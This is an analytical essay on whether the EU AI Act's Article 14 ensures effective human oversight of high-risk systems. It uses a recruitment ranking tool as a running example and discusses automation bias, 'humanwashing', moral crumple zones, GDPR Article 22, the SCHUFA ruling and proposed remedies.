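Documents and controls are not legally enough. Article 14(1) requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* interprets this word as a threshold that oversight measures meet only if they are capable of reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. On this reading, a provider whose measures fall short has not complied, even if its documentation is complete.

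On this reading, a provider can't comply just by working through the five abilities in Article 14(4). The paper describes that list as loosely structured. It includes a concrete item, the stop button, alongside a vague duty to enable an understanding of the system's limits. The list also doesn't mention the system's input, although an overseer may need to see it. If a scanned CV reaches the ranking tool as a blank page, a recruiter who sees only the score and the reasons for it may never find out.

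Even a provider that follows a harmonised standard benefits only from a presumption of conformity, so in a dispute a court would still have to examine whether the provider's measures are effective. According to the paper, standards bodies might write standards that fail this examination because Article 14 gives them so little guidance, and defining effectiveness is likely to be one of the courts' main tasks in the coming years.

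In practice, the critics are closer to the truth. The Act lets providers of most Annex III systems assess their own products and does not expressly require them to test whether overseers catch errors. An authority that investigates later has to show that the design falls below a threshold that no court has yet defined. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* treats effectiveness as a matter of degree and also leaves open how much is enough in a given context.

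The first step should therefore say that the Act requires effective oversight, but that a company can usually get its product onto the market by documenting procedures. This weaker claim is about enforcement, not the law's content, and it is enough for the rest of the argument. The remedy also changes, because legislators would have to rewrite Article 14 if it only required paperwork, whereas authorities, courts and standards bodies can partly correct weak enforcement under the present text.

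### Whether overseers can fail with every control in place

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight from around the world, more than half of them laws or bills. Of these, 20 restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". He concluded that most research shows that people cannot reliably do what any of the three approaches requires.

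His examples include people who trust a system too much and people who depart from it for bad reasons. Police officers in London judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and many were harsher towards Black defendants than white ones with the same risk score. These judges had as much discretion as a law could give them, and they introduced a new bias by using it.

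Green traces the difficulty to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An organisation buys a system because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Checking a prediction can be harder than making one, especially if the system's reasoning is obscure.

Green's conclusion is too sweeping for Article 14, however. He defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular result. That leaves out staff who compare results over weeks, whom Article 14 also covers. Even under his definition, overseers sometimes catch errors. He mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many errors made by a screening tool, and the clinicians in the later knee study caught about two thirds of the AI's mistakes. The second step of the argument is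 only that overseers *can* fail with every control in place, and the evidence supports that.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* is more useful for predicting when they will fail. It sets out four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective. The table applies these conditions to an invented employer whose paperwork is in order.

| Condition | What the file shows | What happens at work | Closest rule in the Act |
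|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power: the overseer can change the outcome | The screen has an override control | A manager routinely restores the tool's order | Article 14(4)(d) and (e) |
| Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the risk and how to avert it | The recruiter has taken a course | The screen doesn't show that the tool could not read a CV | Article 14(4)(a) and (c) |
| Self-control: the overseer can stay attentive and carry out a decision | The manual tells recruiters to remain alert | After 200 files, the recruiter can no longer concentrate | Partly Article 14(4)(b) |
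| Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk | The job description mentions fairness | The recruiter earns a bonus for filling posts quickly | Hardly any |

The Act addresses intentions least because, as the paper notes, the law regulates what people do, not why. Yet a recruiter can have a bad motive without being a bad person. In the paper's example, a human resources manager must invite only the best candidates and also prevent unfairness. If preventing unfairness means inviting people who appear less suitable, the manager cannot do both jobs well. An employer could resolve this by making someone else responsible for preventing unfairness, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires it to.

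### Whether weak oversight makes a system unsafe

A system can be safe even if its overseers catch few of its errors. Suppose recruiters working alone wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants, while a tool wrongly rejects 4% and its overseers correct none of these errors. Oversight has failed completely, but suitable applicants are rejected less often than before. A system's safety depends on how many errors it makes, how serious they are and what would happen without it.

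The third step is only that a compliant system *can* be unsafe. Article 82 of the Act would be unnecessary if compliance guaranteed safety, because it lets authorities act against a system that meets all the requirements but still presents a risk.

The risk is greatest when a company relies on oversight it has never measured. For example, an employer might accept a 10% error rate in a cheap tool because it expects recruiters to catch 80% of the wrong recommendations, which would leave 2%. If recruiters catch only 40%, 6% remain, not counting the correct recommendations that recruiters wrongly change. A better tool with a 5% error rate would have produced fewer errors with no human review at all. The employer's belief in oversight made the outcome worse, because without that belief it would have bought the better tool.

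### How a reviewer makes a system look acceptable

Green most fears that human oversight policies give officials and the public a "false sense of security" about algorithms that an agency should have improved or rejected. These policies also let an agency describe the same system in two ways. For example, Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for sorting jobseekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that a person would review.

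Courts have reasoned similarly. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, because judges kept their discretion in sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence, finding that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning, because a score that may not change any sentence cannot improve sentencing, which leaves no reason to use it.

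The court contradicts itself more clearly in its treatment of this one sentence than in its general rule. A judge can give a score some weight, so that it changes the result in a few close cases without determining it in most. But a court that defends a tool on the ground that it made no difference has not explained why judges should have it.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson and colleagues extend the criticism to marketing and public debate. They model their term on "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. A company humanwashes when it advertises a "human in the loop" to present a system as favourably as possible, without disclosing what that person can or cannot do. A common definition of "human in the loop" requires human input only "at some level", which would include someone who labelled training data but never sees a decision about an applicant.

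The paper also objects to the word "loop". In robotics, sensors send information to a controller and instructions travel back to the machine, so an operator can literally be part of a loop. Some learning systems also have a loop, because they learn from people's corrections to their outputs. A tool that ranks applicants has no such return path when it is in use, so the word suggests a form of control that does not exist.

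Wilson and colleagues blame legislation for part of the problem. The EU's planned AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. That gave companies a reason to claim human involvement without describing it. The AI Act gives them less reason to do so, because under the Commission's draft guidelines a promise of human review does not take a system out of the high-risk category.

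*Humanwashing*, an essay that does not measure how common the practice is, ends with questions a buyer could ask any vendor. Does the person take part in training the system or in its decisions? What effect does the person have on those decisions? Is there any evidence of that effect? The provider of the ranking tool could answer the last question with a catch rate and a false override rate.

Misleading claims of this kind matter because, as research cited by Laux suggests, people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is in the loop. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* points out that the Act's human oversight requirement is also meant to build trust and so encourage organisations to adopt AI. If the oversight does not work, the requirement will have led people to accept a system they had good reason to doubt.

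### How the reviewer takes the blame

When an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest person, a pattern Elish (2019) named in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor because they thought the system held too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, and the tank whose reading the operators relied on stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about the pipe trouble that set off the accident. Yet within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* blamed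 the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

Aviation shows how certification can contribute to human operators being blamed when a system fails. Under the American rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over in an emergency. People are bad at such sudden handovers, partly because their skills decline when the autopilot does most of the flying. The certificate covers the software but not how pilots and software work together. If that cooperation breaks down, only the pilots can officially have failed. It broke down in this way before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people.

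Article 14 improves on this on paper by making the interaction between people and the system a legal requirement. But an assessor who only confirmed that the ranking tool has an override control would repeat the mistake. The tool would pass, and any error that got through would look like the recruiter's fault.

Green describes a more recent case from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. His department disciplined two officers, who had been careless but had not made the decision to buy the system.

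The pattern has exceptions. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed its manufacturer instead of the technicians. Elish attributes this partly to timing, since the accidents became widely known only after months of investigation, and partly to the technicians having no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned. Discrimination by a ranking tool would probably resemble this case, because people discover it slowly, by comparing thousands of results. A recruiter would be more likely to lose their job over a single shocking rejection that reached the newspapers.

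Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. A recruiter facing discipline at work has a good defence in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, which argues that overseers are morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to it. An employer that blames a recruiter for missing an error is therefore claiming that the recruiter had the time, information and authority to catch it, and should be able to prove this.

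### What data protection law already requires

EU law was dealing with token human involvement before the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If "solely" is taken literally, a company could have someone click "confirm" on each result and argue that Article 22 no longer applies.

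Data protection authorities rejected this interpretation early on. Green quotes their former EU-level body, the Article 29 Working Party, which wrote in 2018 that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". It expected the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all relevant information. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office also advised that a decision stays within Article 22 if a person has "rubberstamped" it.

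Both bodies also suggested that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. Green objects that frequent overrides give only the appearance of quality control, because people tend to override algorithms in harmful ways. A recruiter who moved two applicants at random in every ranking would look independent but make the results worse. A high rate of agreement is a good reason to examine a sample of decisions more closely, but it cannot prove that the review was a formality.

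In December 2023, the Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores for how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank usually cannot explain a score that someone else calculated.

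The judgment focuses on what determines the outcome rather than on who formally decides. The score fell under Article 22 even though a bank employee signed the refusal. Corrêa and colleagues cite the case, together with a ruling on the screening of air passengers' data (C-817/19), as evidence that the Court links meaningful human intervention to the fairness of a decision. It is less certain how far *SCHUFA* applies beyond credit scores. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* treats it as an open question when a ranking or recommendation counts as a decision under Article 22. The provider of the ranking tool could also argue that, unlike SCHUFA, it only processes data on the employer's behalf.

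*Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that Article 14 requires more than Article 22 of the GDPR. As worded, Article 22 depends on whether a human was involved in the decision, while Article 14 depends on whether a human can oversee the system effectively. A clerk who approves every result without looking would count as human involvement under the wording of Article 22, but not as effective oversight under Article 14.

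| | Article 22 GDPR | Article 14 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did a person take a real part in the decision? | Can people effectively oversee the system? |
| Scope | Automated decisions with serious effects on individuals | High-risk AI systems, including some that make no decisions about individuals |
| Who must comply | The organisation responsible for the decision | The provider, through Article 16 |
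| If human review is a token | The decision needs one of the exceptions, and safeguards usually apply | The system may not meet the requirements for sale |
| In application | Since May 2018 | From December 2027 for Annex III systems |

The paper is right about the wording, but the contrast is smaller in practice because the authorities already read Article 22 as requiring competent reviewers with real authority. Article 22 also has the advantage of giving the affected person a right, which Article 14 does not. A rejected applicant can rely on that right now, against the employer, without persuading an authority that the product's design is defective. If the employer relies on consent or a contract to decide automatically, the applicant can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

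As Green points out, this right also has limits. People have to ask for a review after the decision has already harmed them, and many won't know that they can. The right's wording may change too. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the larger package from which the EU separated the AI Act amendments would also amend the GDPR. In late September 2026, Supramundane Agency's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026) was still advising negotiators on which data provisions to keep.

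### What defenders of procedures can reply

Defenders of procedural requirements can argue that an authority cannot watch every recruiter, but it can check whether a control, a training record or a log exists. Companies also need to know in advance what the law expects of them. The controls matter too, because if the ranking tool had no way to change a ranking, its catch rate would be zero by design.

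Better records could also narrow the gap between procedural and substantive oversight. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a discussion among users of a Commission online platform, opens with a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, many organisations could produce a record of the override, but far fewer could show what the clinician saw, how much confidence the system reported, or whether the clinician could still have prevented the action. One participant, Royce Priem, adds that nobody can reconstruct some of these facts afterwards, so the system has to record them at the time.

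These are the views of individual users, not the Commission's, but the suggestion is practical. A log showing that the recruiter had the full CV open for four minutes before the rejection went out is much better evidence of review than a signature. It would still not show whether the recruiter judged the application well. Inspectable procedures can establish that an overseer had a fair chance to catch an error, but someone has to review the decisions themselves to assess the overseer's judgment.

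Defenders can also point out that Article 14 is one safeguard among several, meant for the risks that the others leave. People who catch 40% of the remaining errors may be worth having. This reply holds if the provider designed the rest of the system as if overseers would catch nothing, but not if it accepted a higher error rate because it was counting on them. An authority could test this by asking whether the provider would still consider the system safe if overseers caught half as many errors as it assumes.

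Another defence is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. Corrêa and colleagues identify three ways in which human oversight can make decisions fairer: reducing bias and errors, ensuring that somebody is accountable, and bringing in empathy. They give the example of a teacher who notices that a student keeps doing badly, talks to the student and discovers a learning disability, undiagnosed mental health problems or siblings who need care. An AI system that grades exams could mark every paper correctly and still miss such problems, so the share of errors a teacher catches would not measure this contribution.

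This is a limit of the performance measures, and it also matters for dignity. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want a person to listen to them, even if the decision stays the same. But this defence does not justify token oversight. A clerk who confirms 300 decisions a day does not listen to the applicants, and an applicant can't usefully contest a decision before a reviewer who has no power to change it. The Act also gives this defence only modest support. Article 14(2) mentions risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but not autonomy or empathy, and Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly puts their three aims into practice.

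They argue that human oversight makes it easier to hold someone liable, because an AI system has no legal personality. If the person held liable is the recruiter, this is close to what Elish warns against. Liability does not require an individual reviewer, since the provider and the employer have legal personality and far more control over the system. Oversight supports accountability when it helps establish which of them caused the harm.

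### The complaint that the rules demand too much

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, published on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, Raposo (2026) criticises the Act for overregulating and for demanding too much of high-risk systems. She thinks the Digital Omnibus missed an opportunity to correct this, and that its changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy the legislators time. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 13 and 14, so providers will face the same two requirements in 2027 as they would have in 2026.

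Her complaint is part of a wider dispute about how far the EU should loosen its digital rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry finds the deregulation too slow, while digital rights groups think it goes too far.

Raposo and Green could both be right, though they seem to contradict each other, because a rule can burden companies heavily without protecting people much. A small provider that spends months on documents nobody uses has reason to complain, and so does an applicant whom those documents fail to protect. Both would gain if the provider wrote less and spent the time watching ten recruiters use its review screen.

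The two positions do conflict over the cost of proof. Showing that oversight works costs more than showing that a procedure exists, and measuring rare errors reliably can take hundreds of hours of review. If every small provider had to run a large experiment, some useful products would never reach the market. An authority could limit the burden by accepting small tests that reveal gross failures and requiring larger ones only where errors are serious or hard to reverse.

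### Comparing the remedies

Green would keep human oversight but require government agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it. The agency would publish a report explaining why the algorithm suits the decision and giving evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

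The report would first address whether the use crosses a "red line". Green thinks some uses, such as police facial recognition, are unjust even if the system is accurate and the overseers are excellent. Whether other uses are acceptable depends on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision requires.

- If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision requires a lot of discretion, people should decide alone.
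- If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision requires little discretion, it can do most of the work, and too much human involvement may make the results worse.
- In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

Hiring requires considerable discretion, so under this scheme a public employer would have to show that its recruiters choose better with the ranking tool than without it. Green suggests cheap laboratory experiments with laypeople to find the obvious problems, then tests with practitioners, and continued monitoring once the system is in use. The closest rule in the AI Act is the impact assessment under Article 27, but it doesn't require deployers to prove that their oversight measures work, and nobody has to approve it.

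The proposal addresses the legitimacy problem most directly, because the agency's leaders have to defend the decision to use the system and can no longer shift responsibility to the reviewer. It works less well for private companies, because no elected body could examine every recruitment program a firm buys. A local council may have trouble judging the evidence in any case.

Laux accepts much of this but starts from the idea, taken from democratic theory, that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, for example through elections and independent courts. He proposes designing oversight in the same way, on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He derives six principles: justification, limited terms of office, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, accountability before courts, and transparency.

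Laux also separates people who take part in a decision from people who review it afterwards, because they fail in different ways. A recruiter may lack time or defer to the tool, while an outside auditor may be lenient with a company that could hire them again. Rotating auditors would reduce that risk, but each new auditor would know less about the system. Laux acknowledges such trade-offs. He wrote mainly about public institutions and the Commission's draft, but a company could apply most of his principles too.

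Article 14(5) requires two people to verify a remote biometric identification. Laux doubts that two people can improve each other's judgement much, and suggests that this would take a third.

| Rule | False matches wrongly confirmed | True matches wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 20% | 20% |
| Two people must both confirm | 4% | 36% |
| Majority of three | 10% | 10% |

The majority of three is more accurate overall, as Laux expects. But the rule in Article 14(5) is better for innocent people who look like someone on a watch list, and it seems intended to protect them.

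Performance tests are narrower than either of these proposals, but they directly address the claim that procedures can exist while oversight fails. Laux warns, however, that a written justification can make a decision seem certain when people disagree about what a fair outcome is. A good test result also doesn't show whether anyone should be using the system. For example, if a city used face recognition to follow peaceful demonstrators, excellent overseers would only make the surveillance more accurate.

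For such cases, and for systems that people cannot oversee at all, the remaining remedy is to limit or prohibit their use. Green applies the same logic to poor systems, arguing that if an agency would not trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. This rule is useful for buyers but too strict as a general ban. The AI in the knee study was wrong in 9% of readings, yet the clinicians made far fewer errors with it than without it. Before prohibiting a system, a legislator has to compare it with the decisions people would otherwise make.

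| Remedy | What it does best | Main weakness | Is it possible under the current Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public justification and approval (Green) | Makes leaders answer for adopting a system | Hard to apply to private companies | Only in part, through Article 27 |
| Institutionalised distrust (Laux) | Guards against overseers' bad incentives | Its principles can conflict with each other | Yes, but mostly voluntary |
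| Performance tests | Show whether overseers correct errors | Expensive, and silent on whether the use is just | Yes, as evidence of effectiveness under Article 14 |
| Limits on use | Prevent harm that no overseer could stop | May rule out systems that improve decisions | Yes, for banned practices and systems that fail Article 14 |

The remedies work best in order, starting with whether a use is acceptable at all, because a ban makes the other questions unnecessary. A performance test should come next, since a public justification without that evidence would only add paperwork. Independent reviewers can then check whether the result still holds a year later. Only the public approval that Green wants would clearly need new legislation. A provider could start testing its overseers now, and a court that takes the word "effectively" seriously could hold a failure to test against it.
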